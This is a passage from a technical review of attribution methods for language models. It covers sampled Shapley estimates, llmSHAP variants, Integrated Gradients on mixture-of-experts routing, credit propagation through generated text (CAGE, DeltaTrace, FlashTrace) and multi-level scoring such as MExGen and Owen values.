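One can estimate them by having the model answer each prompt many times and averaging the values. If the software saves these averages and uses them throughout, the scores sum exactly to the estimated total and approach the true averages as the number of answers grows. Naudot and colleagues say that repeated sampling does not restore completeness, which is correct if the software instead draws a new batch of answers for each formula. In the example, averaging 25 draws for $\{a\}$ reduces the standard deviation from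 0.1 to 0.02, but drawing 25 answers for every combination of ten features takes 25,600 runs.

*Improving KernelSHAP* describes an approach that needs less computation. For each sample, it picks a new combination and a new random outcome together, instead of averaging many outcomes for one combination before moving to the next. In the paper's experiments, the estimators that averaged first were too slow to run to convergence. Those experiments used tabular data, where the randomness came from picking a row of the dataset, so the size of the gain for generated text is unknown.

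It also provides a stopping rule, under which sampling ends when the standard deviation of the noisiest score is a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If the noise in one sample is as large as that gap, a 1% threshold requires 10,000 samples and a 10% threshold requires 100.

The analyst can't use completeness to decide when to stop sampling. KernelSHAP, the estimator that this work improves, fits the scores by regression, constrained to sum to the required total. The scores meet this constraint as well after 100 samples as after 10,000.

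The variation in scores between repetitions is a better sign of noise. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026), which values datasets that people contribute to a shared model, treats each random draw as a separate game and defines the mean and variance of the Shapley values across games. For a cached attribution, this means clearing the cache, repeating the whole calculation several times and reporting the spread of each score.

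Even this leaves one random choice if the reference answer stays the same. llmSHAP compares every answer with one sampled answer to the full prompt, and a different reference would change the quantity being explained. Cho and colleagues' results for ambiguous questions suggest that the choice of reference can matter, since answers with similar meanings sometimes had quite different attribution patterns.

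### An ignored feature can still get a score

Caching doesn't restore the guarantee that many users want from the null-player axiom. Suppose the model ignores $b$. Every run with $a$ in the prompt returns 0.6 or 0.4, and every run without $a$ returns 0. The cache might contain these values:

$$v(\emptyset) = 0,\quad v(\{b\}) = 0,\quad v(\{a\}) = 0.6,\quad v(\{a,b\}) = 0.4$$

The scores are then 0.5 for $a$ and −0.1 for $b$. They add up to 0.4, as completeness requires. They also satisfy the null-player axiom, because $b$ is not a null player under the saved values. Adding $b$ to $a$ lowered the value by 0.2, although that drop came from the random draws.

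Naudot and colleagues' results for symmetry and the null player have the same limit. They hold when the observed values are equal, but sampling can make the values differ even for features that the model treats identically. The score of an ignored feature is certain to be zero only in the average game.

An analyst who controls the sampler can avoid the problem by using the same random numbers for every prompt, which amounts to fixing $U$. If the model ignores $b$, its probabilities are the same with and without $b$, so the same random numbers select the same words and $b$ gets an attribution of exactly zero. Caching doesn't guarantee this zero, because it saves answers that the model drew separately for different prompts.

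Setting the temperature to 0 also removes the sampling noise, but the scores then explain the text that the model writes when it always takes the most probable token. That text may not resemble the answers that users receive at a higher temperature.

Linearity also depends on the draws. If an analyst scores the same saved answers for accuracy and politeness, the attribution for the sum of the two scores exactly equals the sum of the separate attributions. If the analyst draws new answers for each calculation, the equality holds only on average.

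### Cheaper variants lose more

llmSHAP has four variants. The standard one draws a new answer for every term in the Shapley formula, and the cached one saves an answer for each combination. The sliding-window variant computes Shapley values within a few neighbouring features at a time, with all other features present, and averages each feature's scores over the windows that contain it. The counterfactual variant removes one feature at a time from the full prompt.

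| Variant | Runs for ten features | Completeness | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10,240 | no | if observed values match | if observed values match |
| Cached | 1,024 | yes | if observed values match | if observed values match |
| Sliding window of three | 64 | no | no | if observed values match |
| Counterfactual | 11 | no | if observed values match | if observed values match |

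The sliding window loses completeness and symmetry even without randomness. For example, a model might have four features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the value $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 x_4$. The value is 3 when all four are present.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 3 |
| Sliding window of two | 1 | 1 | ¾ | ½ | 3¼ |
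| Counterfactual | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The third and fourth features have interchangeable roles, since each is useless without the other. When the window covers the second and third features, the fourth is already present, so the third gets 1 for completing the pair. When the window covers the third and fourth, they get ½ each. The third feature therefore averages ¾. The fourth appears only in the last window and gets ½, so its score is lower only because of its position in the prompt.

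Naudot and colleagues tested the variants on prompts that list a patient's symptoms and ask for the most likely disease. Each prompt had 4 to 10 symptoms, which served as the features, and the model was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini at a temperature of 0.2. Similarity to the standard scores was most stable for the cached variant and fluctuated notably for the counterfactual variant, with a sliding window of three in between. Running time grew exponentially with the number of features for the standard and cached variants, and roughly linearly for the counterfactual and sliding-window variants. The timings are averages of only two runs for each number of features.

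This experiment provides useful evidence about speed but little about the axioms. It compares lists of scores by cosine similarity, which ignores their overall size. The lists (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a similarity of 1, although one sums to 3 and the other to 6, so the measure cannot detect a loss of completeness. The experiment also uses the standard variant as the reference, even though that variant's own scores change from run to run. The cached variant is expected to come closest to this reference because the two have the same scores on average.

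### Switching between experts

Integrated Gradients can fail completeness even without random sampling. Nguyen set OLMoE, the model in the 120-question test, to always output its most probable token, and completeness still failed by a wide margin.

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through the same block of computation in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this block with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores each expert for the token and selects the few with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs using weights that come from the same scores. A change in the input can therefore change the weights smoothly, but it can also abruptly change which experts are selected.

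Suppose two experts tie for the last place, each with a weight of 0.3, and one returns 5 while the other returns 1. An arbitrarily small change in the input can replace the first with the second, which lowers the layer's output by 1.2. Gradients don't include this drop because they measure only the slope on either side of the switch.

A one-input function shows the effect on the scores. Let $f(x) = x$ when $x$ is below ½ and $f(x) = x + 3$ otherwise, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The output rises from 0 to 4, but the slope is 1 everywhere except at the jump, so Integrated Gradients gives $x$ a score of 1, leaving a completeness residual of 3. Taking more steps doesn't help, because each step uses only the slope, which doesn't include the jump.

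The proof of completeness requires the function to be continuous everywhere. Sundararajan and colleagues state this condition in a footnote and note that networks built from several standard components meet it. A router that keeps only the top experts breaks this condition, so the proof does not cover models that use one.

Sensitivity can fail too. If a function is 0 below ½ and 3 above it, its slope is zero on both sides, so a gradient-based method gives its only input a score of zero, even though that input fully determines the output. A word that affects the output only by changing which expert processes a token may also get a score of zero. The null-player axiom and linearity still hold, because an input that doesn't affect the output has a gradient of zero, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients.

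### What freezing the routing does

Nguyen measured the effect of routing on 60 of the 120 questions. In one setting, the router selected experts separately at each point between the baseline and the real input. In the other, the model used the real input's experts at every point, and only their weights could vary.

The measure divides the total residual across an answer's tokens by the total change in their logits. If one token's logit changes by 10 and its scores miss 4 of that change, while another's changes by 1 and its scores are off by 2, the result is 6/11, or 55%. Averaging the two tokens' percentages, 40% and 200%, would give 120%, mostly because of the token whose logit barely changed.

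The median residual was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200 when the routing was recomputed. It fell steadily from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200 when the routing was frozen. The frozen residual was lower on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 of them at 200. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total. They recommend taking more steps if it is further off, but more steps can't remove a residual caused by jumps.

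The experiment is good evidence that routing matters, because the model, the questions and the target tokens are the same in both settings. Jumps may not be the whole explanation, though. With enough steps, the recomputed residual should settle at the net size of the jumps, but it doubles and then falls by more than half. At these step counts, the residual must also contain ordinary integration error, and the experiment doesn't separate that error from the effect of the jumps.

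The frozen residual fell only from 37% to 17% when the number of steps rose from 50 to 200. For a smooth function, the error of the sum that Nguyen uses should fall about fourfold, to around 9%. Perhaps 50 steps are too few for this rule to apply. Rounding may also contribute, because the model ran in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

Nguyen's check on a linear model rules out some simple bugs, such as multiplying the gradients by the wrong differences, but it can't show whether 200 steps are enough for a language model. The gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, so a single step gives the exact answer. A better control would be an ordinary language model without experts, run with the same code at the same step counts.

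Nguyen also ran pilot tests on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B. The recomputed residual was again large and unstable. Freezing the routing changed it substantially but did not make it consistently low. Nguyen writes that the frozen residual is close to zero on other architectures, which would be stronger evidence, but does not name them or give figures. Nguyen concludes that routing is the source of the failure on all of these models, which seems too strong for the two pilots.

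### Freezing changes the question

Freezing the routing also changes the function that the scores explain. In the one-input example, the real input lies above ½, so freezing the switch turns the function into $x + 3$ everywhere. Its value at the baseline is now 3 instead of 0, so the total to attribute falls from 4 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives $x$ a score of 1, which satisfies completeness exactly but leaves out the 3 units that came from the switch.

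Under the attribution contract, the method holds the choice of experts fixed. The attribution then measures how the prompt affects the output given the experts that ran, but it can miss part of a word's full effect, because the word may also influence which experts run. A report should state whether the routing was frozen and which baseline value the residual refers to, since readers could otherwise mistake a low residual for a complete account of the model.

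Another approach is to divide the jumps among the features. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019) splits the path into continuous stretches, where it integrates gradients as usual, and isolated jumps, where it assigns credit separately. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) describes the simplest case, in which the path crosses a threshold in a single feature and that feature gets the whole jump. If a lending model's output rises by 3 when income passes a certain level, income gets credit for the whole increase.

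This works for decision trees, where each threshold applies to one feature. But a router's decision depends on many embedding entries at once, and they all change together along a straight path. A mixture-of-experts model would need a new rule for dividing each jump among the entries, and the choice of rule would affect the scores much as the choice of baseline does.

### The diffusion comparison

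Nguyen also tested Steerling-8B, a diffusion model that starts with a row of masks and fills them in no fixed order. The attribution replays the order in which the model originally filled them, so the order can't change along the path.

| Steps | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 128% |
| 8 | 88% | 72% |
| 32 | 47% | 74% |
| 128 | 26% | 27% |
| 256 | 18% | 21% |
| 512 | not run | 24% |
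| 1,024 | not run | 15% |
| 2,048 | not run | 13% |

The residual mostly falls as the number of steps grows, with small increases at 32 and 512 steps in the version trained to follow instructions. Even 2,048 steps leave 13% of the change unexplained, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues' usual range ends at 300 steps.

Nguyen takes the contrast with OLMoE as evidence that the generation process affects completeness, but acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate this effect, since the two models also differ in architecture, size and training data. Nguyen therefore compares only how the residuals change with more steps, not how large they are. The comparison favours a model built by Nguyen's employer, which is another reason to test models built elsewhere.

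A more basic problem is that left-to-right and diffusion models can each be built with or without experts. OLMoE's frozen residual, 17% at 200 steps, is close to the diffusion model's 18% at 256 steps, which fits the simpler explanation that routing makes the difference. Separating the effect of generation order from that of routing would require comparing left-to-right and diffusion models without experts, then adding experts to each.

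### Outside the impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Integrated Gradients is not complete on a mixture-of-experts model, so Nguyen concludes that the theorem does not cover it there.

That is correct as a statement about the theorem's conditions, but, as with Prospector Heads, it gives users no new guarantee. The same failure can still occur. The theorem's proof uses two one-feature models, one rising and one falling near the input, which both get a score of 0. Suppose we add the same jump of 3 to both at $x = 0.5$, far from the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Each model's output now rises by 3 between the baseline and the input, but Integrated Gradients misses the jump, so both scores are still 0. The method is no longer complete, and the user still can't tell the rising model from the falling one.

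Freezing the switch in these two models makes the method complete again, and the scores remain 0. But freezing also restores the conditions of the impossibility theorem, so the theorem applies to the frozen models.

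## How should credit pass through text the model wrote itself?

A word in the prompt can change what the model writes early on, and the model then reads that text when it writes the rest. Holding the generated text fixed leaves out this influence, just as freezing the model's routing leaves out any influence a word has by changing which experts run.

### Two routes from the prompt to a word

In the earlier example, the model continued a prompt about France with "Paris, on the Seine". To separate the routes by which "France" affects "Seine", one can change the country in the prompt and the city in the generated prefix independently. Suppose the results are:

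| Country in the prompt | City in the generated prefix | Probability of "Seine" |
|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | 0.95 |
| Italy | Paris | 0.90 |
| France | Rome | 0.03 |
| Italy | Rome | 0.01 |

If "Paris" stays in place, changing the country hardly affects the probability of "Seine", so the direct influence of "France" is small. Changing the city removes almost all of that probability. If the model writes "Rome" whenever the prompt mentions Italy, most of the influence of "France" on "Seine" is indirect, through the generated text. Neither the prompt-conditioned nor the local contract credits "France" for this indirect influence.

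Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaTrace* that even when a generated token is held fixed, the numbers the model computes at its position still change with the prompt, and the model uses them to compute later tokens. Scores computed with the text fixed therefore include some influence that passes through generated tokens, and leave out only the influence that depends on the model writing different words.

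### What scoring the original text measures

The span-level contract measures how probable the original text remains under altered prompts, not what the model would have written instead.

Suppose the prompt is "Answer in one word. What is the capital of France?" and the model writes "Paris". Without the first sentence, the model would write "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability that it starts with "Paris" might fall from 0.95 to 0.05. The first sentence then gets a credit of about 2.9 in log-probability, although the model would have named the same city without it. A large fall in the log-probability of the original response can mean that the model would give a different answer or that it would word the same answer differently.

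Having the model write a new answer for each altered prompt would distinguish these cases. Nguyen counts that as a different contract, and says a test of span-level scores should re-score the original text. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, make the same distinction for chains of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. They use "local causality" for effects within one fixed text, and contrast it with resampling, in which the model rewrites its reasoning after each change. Resampling takes far more compute, because the model has to generate text instead of only scoring it.

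Fixed-text scoring leaves nothing out when explaining the probability of a complete text, because the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the text. The credit "France" receives for "Paris, on the Seine" already includes its effect on "Paris", so adding credit that "Seine" passes back through "Paris" would count some of the same influence twice. Credit needs to pass through generated text only when someone wants to explain part of the text, such as the final answer, and treats the rest as an intermediate step.

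### CAGE step by step

In December 2025, Walker and Ewetz published Context Attribution via Graph Explanations (CAGE), a method for passing credit through text the model wrote itself. It takes four steps to turn the scores from any ordinary attribution method into credit for the prompt.

1. Run the method on every generated token, with all earlier tokens eligible for credit. Put the scores in a table with one row for each generated token and one column for each token it could depend on.
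2. Replace negative scores with zero and divide each row by its sum, so that every row is non-negative and adds up to 1.
3. Read the table as a graph. Each token is a node, and each score is the weight of an arrow from an earlier token to a later one.
4. For every path from a prompt token to the output, multiply the weights along the path. Add up the products.

If $A$ is the normalised table, with rows of zeros added for the prompt tokens, one formula covers all the paths:

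$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

$A$ holds the direct arrows, $A^2$ the paths with one token in between, and so on. The sum ends because no path can have more arrows than there are generated tokens. To explain an output of several tokens, CAGE adds up their rows of $Y$.

Anyone who implements CAGE should use this formula rather than the paper's sum for a single token, which, read literally, covers only paths with at most one token in between. If the first generated token depends only on the prompt, the second depends half on the prompt and half on the first, and the third depends only on the second, that sum gives the prompt a credit of 0.5 for the third token instead of 1.

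The matrix formula works the same way for a small example with two prompt tokens, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and two generated tokens, $g_1$ and $g_2$:

| Generated token | from $p_1$ | from $p_2$ | from $g_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| $g_2$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The direct scores for $g_2$ rank $p_2$ ahead of $p_1$. But $g_2$ takes most of its credit from $g_1$, which came mainly from $p_1$. Passing that 0.7 back gives

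$$p_1: 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.73, \qquad p_2: 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.27$$

and reverses the ranking. The practice that Walker and Ewetz want to replace, which they call row attribution, throws away the 0.7 and reports only 0.1 and 0.2. If the output is both generated tokens, CAGE reports 1.63 for $p_1$ and 0.37 for $p_2$. Here $g_1$ counts once as part of the output and again as a route to $g_2$, which is the double counting described above.

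Walker and Ewetz require two properties of the graph. The first, causality, means that arrows run only from earlier tokens to later generated ones, which matches the order in which the model writes and rules out loops. The second is that the weights arriving at each generated token are non-negative and sum to 1. They argue that negative weights would make signs flip along a path and let effects cancel, while weights without a fixed sum could grow uncontrollably. These constraints also keep every weight between 0 and 1, so a user can hide weak arrows by setting a threshold.

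### How well CAGE does in tests

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with row attribution on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They worked with whole sentences to save computation. Five base methods supplied the scores:

- deleting a sentence and measuring the fall in log-probability;
- deleting it and measuring how far the whole next-token distribution moves;
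- replacing its words with another model's guesses;
- Integrated Gradients with 20 steps;
- Integrated Gradients multiplied by attention, the weights with which the model reads earlier tokens.

There were three datasets. In Facts, the model has to list three of nine Wikipedia claims. MorehopQA contains questions that take several steps to answer, such as how many letters lie between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. Math contains word problems with irrelevant sentences added.

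The main test deletes prompt sentences in order of their scores and uses two metrics, RISE and MAS, to summarise how fast the probability of the original output falls. On MorehopQA and Facts, CAGE won all 40 comparisons with the two larger models, by 11% on average and 30% at most, and all 40 with the smaller models. It also won all 40 on Math, by 16% on average.

The direction of the effect is convincing, but the 120 wins are not independent because they share models, examples and closely related metrics. The gains also vary a lot. With Qwen 3 8B on MorehopQA, CAGE improved the first base method's RISE score from 0.305 to 0.230 (lower is better). With the same model on Facts, it improved the second base method's score only from 0.185 to 0.184.

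The paper's headline figure, an average gain of up to 40%, comes from a different test on Math. That test counts how many of the problem's original sentences receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons on this test. But an equal split is a strange target, because some sentences in a problem can matter more than others.

### What the normalisation throws away

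CAGE removes negative scores before propagation starts. A prompt sentence that counted against the model's conclusion then looks the same as one that had no effect on it. Walker and Ewetz accept that negative scores can carry valuable information but found that keeping them made the propagated values unstable.

Their own ablation gives little support for removing negative scores in particular. They ran three versions of CAGE on 100 MorehopQA examples with Qwen 3 8B:

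| RISE score (lower is better) | Sentence deletion | Attention times Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No propagation | 0.241–0.246 | 0.364 |
| Raw scores | 0.214 | 0.354 |
| Negative scores removed | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Negative scores removed, rows sum to 1 | 0.186 | 0.351 |

Removing the negative scores hardly improved the sentence-deletion results, but making the rows sum to 1 did. With the other base method, the results were slightly better without making the rows sum to 1, although Walker and Ewetz write that relaxing either constraint consistently makes the results worse.

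Dividing by the row's sum also erases the size of the effects, so a token that depended heavily on the prompt and a token that the model would have written anyway both get a total of 1. In the example of the false chief executive, a small total showed that the document barely mattered. CAGE's scores can't show this because they no longer add up to a change in log-probability.

DeltaTrace, from October 2026, keeps both the signs and the total. It scores a stored response twice, once with the real context and once with end-of-sequence tokens in place of the context tokens to explain. It then passes the difference in log-probability back through the model's operations in a single sweep. Where a gradient method uses the slope at one point, DeltaTrace uses the slope of the line between the two runs:

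$$\text{slope} = \frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

Here $a$ is an operation's input, $h$ is its output, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the runs with the masked and real context, respectively. For $h = a^2$ with $a$ rising from 1 to 3, the output rises by 8. The slope at the end point is 6, which would predict a rise of 12. The slope between the points is 4, which gives exactly 8. When an operation multiplies two inputs and both change, DeltaTrace splits the joint effect equally between them. The scores therefore satisfy completeness by construction, but the equal split is a convention, as it is with the Shapley value.

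Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B against six methods, including FlashTrace, which passes credit back through the reasoning. DeltaTrace had the best RISE score on 10 of 13 tasks and the best MAS score on 11. On competition maths problems, its RISE score was 0.232, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace (lower is better). It did worse on RISE when a question asked for several facts at once. With eight facts, it scored 0.429 against 0.352.

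These results don't isolate the value of negative scores, because the two methods differ in almost everything else and Liang and colleagues set negative scores to zero for the MAS test. The results do fit the earlier point about complete texts, since the test re-scores the whole response and DeltaTrace explains that same score, holding the response's words fixed and assigning them no credit.

### Does multiplying scores estimate an intervention?

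The 0.63 that $p_1$ receives through $g_1$ may not correctly predict how $g_2$ would change if someone changed $p_1$ and let the model rewrite $g_1$. Multiplying effects along a path gives the right answer when each effect is linear and the output of one step is the input of the next, but generated text meets neither condition.

The method that Wei and colleagues built, AttriCoT, makes the mismatch visible. It splits a prompt and a response into units such as sentences, deletes each one in turn, and measures the average log-probability per token of every later unit. It then fits an equation for each generated unit $y_t$:

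$$\log p(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\,[x_s \text{ present}] + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\,[y_\tau \text{ present}]$$

Each $\alpha$ is the effect of a prompt unit, and each $\beta$ is the effect of an earlier generated unit. If units are deleted only one at a time and the fit has no penalty, each coefficient is the fall in log-probability when that unit is missing. Scoring all the pairs takes about 50 runs for a prompt and response with 50 units in total. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, Wei and colleagues report scores up to 15–30% better, depending on the model, than an earlier method that masks sentences.

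These coefficients describe real deletions, which makes them better evidence than attention weights. Chaining them still requires a further assumption, because the left side of the equation is how probable a unit is, while the right side is whether a unit is present. If deleting a prompt sentence lowers the log-probability of $y_1$ by 2, $y_1$ becomes about seven times less likely, but we still don't know what the model would write in its place or how the replacement would affect $y_2$.

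Suppose a model always writes the most probable sentence. If deleting a prompt sentence lowers the probability of $y_1$ from 0.99 to 0.60, the model still writes $y_1$ and the later text stays the same. In a second example, a deletion lowers the probability of $y_1$ from 0.55 to 0.40, and another sentence becomes more probable. The text then changes, even though the log-probability of $y_1$ fell by less than in the first example.

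Multiplying scores can also credit the wrong prompt sentence when a generated sentence contains more than one fact. Suppose a model writes "Lena is 40 and has three sons" and then "They share 12 apples, so each gets four", taking the age, the number of sons and the number of apples from three different prompt sentences. If the first generated sentence's credit is split equally between its two sources, and the second's is split 0.6 to the first generated sentence and 0.4 to the prompt sentence about apples, CAGE gives 0.3 to the prompt sentence about Lena's age. Yet changing her age to 41 would change only the first generated sentence, and the answer would still be four. Scoring individual tokens would reduce this problem, since "each gets four" depends on "three" and not on "40".

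Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as a structured abstraction that treats influence as linear, and do not claim that it describes the model's internal computation. But they sometimes infer more from a path than it supports. In one Facts example, CAGE credits a claim that the model had already listed, which they take as a sign that the model keeps track of earlier claims to avoid repeating them. But the claim would get that credit whenever the later output put any weight on the sentence that copied it, whatever the reason.

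### Credit over long reasoning

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, so most of the text they read when answering is their own. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, tested how this affects attribution on a retrieval task with Qwen3-8B. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the answer's credit rose from about 80% to over 90%. Even with generated tokens left out of the ranking, the share of relevant prompt tokens in the top tenth fell from 26% to below 10%.

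If 90% of each generated token's credit goes to earlier generated tokens, a path back to the prompt has about ten links on average. If the base method also sends 5% of the credit to the wrong token at each link, about 60% of the credit passes correctly through ten links, and about 36% through twenty. CAGE makes every row sum to 1, so checking the total does not reveal these errors.

FlashTrace, Pan and colleagues' method, follows only a few links. It first attributes the answer to all the text before it, then weights the reasoning tokens by their scores and attributes them together as a single target. In most of their experiments, they run this second step only once. If 10% of the credit reaches the prompt at each step, FlashTrace then assigns the prompt 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, and drops the rest. Treating the reasoning as one target also makes FlashTrace fast. For 5,000 generated tokens,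 it took under 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative they tested took over 38 minutes.

Following every token separately scored somewhat better than FlashTrace on MorehopQA (a RISE of 0.116 compared with 0.128), but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.7. The longer paths therefore seem to add useful information despite their errors, at least for reasoning of this length.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, keep all the paths but can discount the long ones. Their method, VTRACE, explains models that read images as well as text, and weights a path with $\tau$ links by $\gamma^\tau$. With $\gamma = 0.8$, a ten-link path counts for about a tenth of its product. The discount limits the effect of accumulated errors but favours evidence the model used shortly before the answer. In one example, the relevant part of an image, an officer's cap, ranked 164th of 176 patches by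 direct credit, 51st by the strongest path and 2nd by all paths together.

VTRACE also removes negative contributions, but it restores some of the lost information about size. It masks the image, the text and both together, measures how far the response's log-probability falls each time, and uses Shapley values computed from these drops to set the total credit for images and for text. The propagated scores only divide each total within that kind of input.

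In conversations with agents, the links can be whole turns. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces a reply back through the assistant's earlier turns to the message or tool result where a piece of information first appeared. Tracing this way raised the score for recovering the correct links between turns by 23 to 44 percentage points with two of its base scorers. Recursive tracing gave some credit to more than 50% of the true sources two links away from the reply, while direct attribution did so for fewer than 20%.

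But recursion also raised the share of sources found from 40% to 77% on one dataset when the base scorer was a text search that didn't use the model. A higher share is therefore useful for tracing where information in a conversation came from, but it isn't evidence of how the model used that information.

The evidence for recursion also depends on how recovery is measured. On a task that requires following two variable assignments, Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace recovered 70% of the relevant tokens, while IFR, a method without recursion, recovered 14%. When Liang and colleagues measured recovery within the body of the passage on the same released examples, FlashTrace recovered 72% and IFR 81%. The earlier gap may therefore be due more to which tokens were allowed in the ranking than to the value of following the reasoning.

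The deletion tests of CAGE, FlashTrace, DeltaTrace and VTRACE all re-score stored text, so none of them shows whether the model would have reached a different answer. Testing that requires changing a passage of the prompt, letting the model reason again many times, and counting how often the answer changes. This takes too much compute to do for every sentence of a long document, but it is practical for the three or four that a propagated map ranks highest.

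## Should credit go to tokens, longer passages or combinations?

To test the three or four passages that an attribution map ranks highest, someone must first decide what counts as a passage. That decision changes the scores, even for a method that satisfies all of Shapley's axioms.

### The same output at two levels

Suppose a model's output is 1 if three particular tokens are all in the prompt and 0 otherwise. Sentence A contains two of them and sentence B contains the third. If the tokens are the features, their roles are interchangeable, so each gets ⅓ of the credit and the scores for sentence A add up to ⅔. If the sentences are the features, the output is 1 only when both are present, so each gets ½.

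Both calculations are correct. They differ because only the token-level calculation includes prompts with just half of sentence A. The tokenizer also affects the result. If it splits one of A's tokens in two and the model needs both pieces, each of the four required tokens gets ¼ and A's total rises to ¾, although the text is the same.

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, makes the token scores agree with the group scores. It starts from a fixed grouping and averages only over orders in which the members of each group arrive together. In half of these orders B comes last, so its token completes the set and gets the credit. In the other half A comes last, and the credit goes to whichever of its two tokens arrives second.

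| Method | A's first token | A's second token | B's token | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of tokens | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| Shapley value of sentences | – | – | – | ½ | ½ |
| Owen value | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The Owen values in a group always add up to the group's own Shapley value, but the method gives up symmetry between tokens in different groups. If group A has two tokens and group B has one, B's token can get twice as much credit as either of A's for the same role. The group totals also depend on how the tokens are grouped, so a report should state the grouping. PartitionSHAP computes Owen values for a tree of nested text spans.

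Integrated Gradients gives consistent scores for tokens and sentences without needing a grouping. To score sentences, one can use a single variable per sentence that moves all its tokens together from the baseline to their actual values. Increasing these variables at the same rate follows the same straight path as scoring the tokens individually, so a sentence's score is always the sum of its tokens' scores. For example, suppose the output is the product of three inputs, two in sentence A and one in sentence B, with a baseline of zeros. A then gets ⅔ of the credit at both levels. This agreement doesn't settle whether ⅔ or an equal split of ½ is the better answer. For someone deciding which sentence to remove, ½ seems better, because removing either one has the same effect.

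### From paragraphs down to words

Scoring every word of a long document takes many model runs, and the resulting scores can be hard to read. MExGen (Monteiro Paes and colleagues) first scores large units such as sentences, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words and scores the resulting mix of large and small units. It splits the units whose scores, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, exceed a threshold and rank among the top few.

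If a document has 40 sentences of 20 words each, deleting one word at a time takes 800 runs, while deleting one sentence at a time takes 40. Splitting the three highest-scoring sentences into words gives 37 sentences and 60 words to delete in a second round, which takes 97 runs and brings the total to 137.

The selection rule can split unimportant sentences and leave important ones whole. The top unit always gets a rescaled score of 1, so MExGen splits it even if no sentence had much effect. A sentence that strongly counted against the output gets −1 and stays whole. If two sentences state the same fact, deleting either one changes little, so MExGen might not split either. Token scores also need not sum to the score of their sentence. In the three-token example, deleting sentence A lowers the output by 1, but deleting either of its two tokens also lowers it by 1, so the token scores sum to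 2.

Within each round, MExGen can delete one unit at a time, estimate Shapley values with L-SHAP, or fit a linear model with C-LIME. C-LIME typically uses 5 or 10 runs per unit, while the standard LIME it is based on uses thousands by default and often deletes much of the text at once.

To compare methods, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted up to 20% of the tokens in order of importance and measured how much the output changed. Some of their results are below, and higher scores are better. XSUM and CNN/DM are collections of news articles to summarise, and SQuAD contains questions about short passages.

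| Dataset and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | One unit at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/DM, Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| CNN/DM, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| SQuAD, Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP on seven of the eight combinations of dataset and model, and the table shows the exception. The three versions use the same units and score almost the same, which suggests that the units matter more than the choice among these algorithms. But the algorithm can matter too, since C-LIME did clearly better than Captum's version of LIME with the same units and number of runs.

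MExGen also scored higher than the models' own rankings of their input, called self-explanations. On XSUM with the small model Granite-3.3-8B, MExGen scored about 19 and self-explanation scored 9.5. The gap was much smaller on CNN/DM with DeepSeek-V3, where MExGen scored 14.1 and self-explanation scored 13.5.

The choice of scalarizer, the rule that turns generated text into a number, strongly affects the ranking. One option is the average log-probability of the original output's tokens. The others compare the original output with a new one generated from each altered document, for example by BERTScore. On XSUM with a small summarisation model, the attributions from BERTScore and another similarity measure had a rank correlation of 0.91, while the log-probability attributions correlated with the rest at only 0.43 to 0.58.

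This divide probably reflects the difference between re-scoring the original text and letting the model write something else. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probability where it is available, because its rankings also did well when they measured the effect of deletions with other scalarizers. For models that return only text, BERTScore came closest to log-probability.

### Whole instructions or summed tokens

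Programmers rarely think about a prompt one token at a time. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureSHAP, which computes Shapley values for whole requirements or program statements. A prompt of 200 tokens might have only eight such features, which would reduce the number of combinations from $2^{200}$ to 256.

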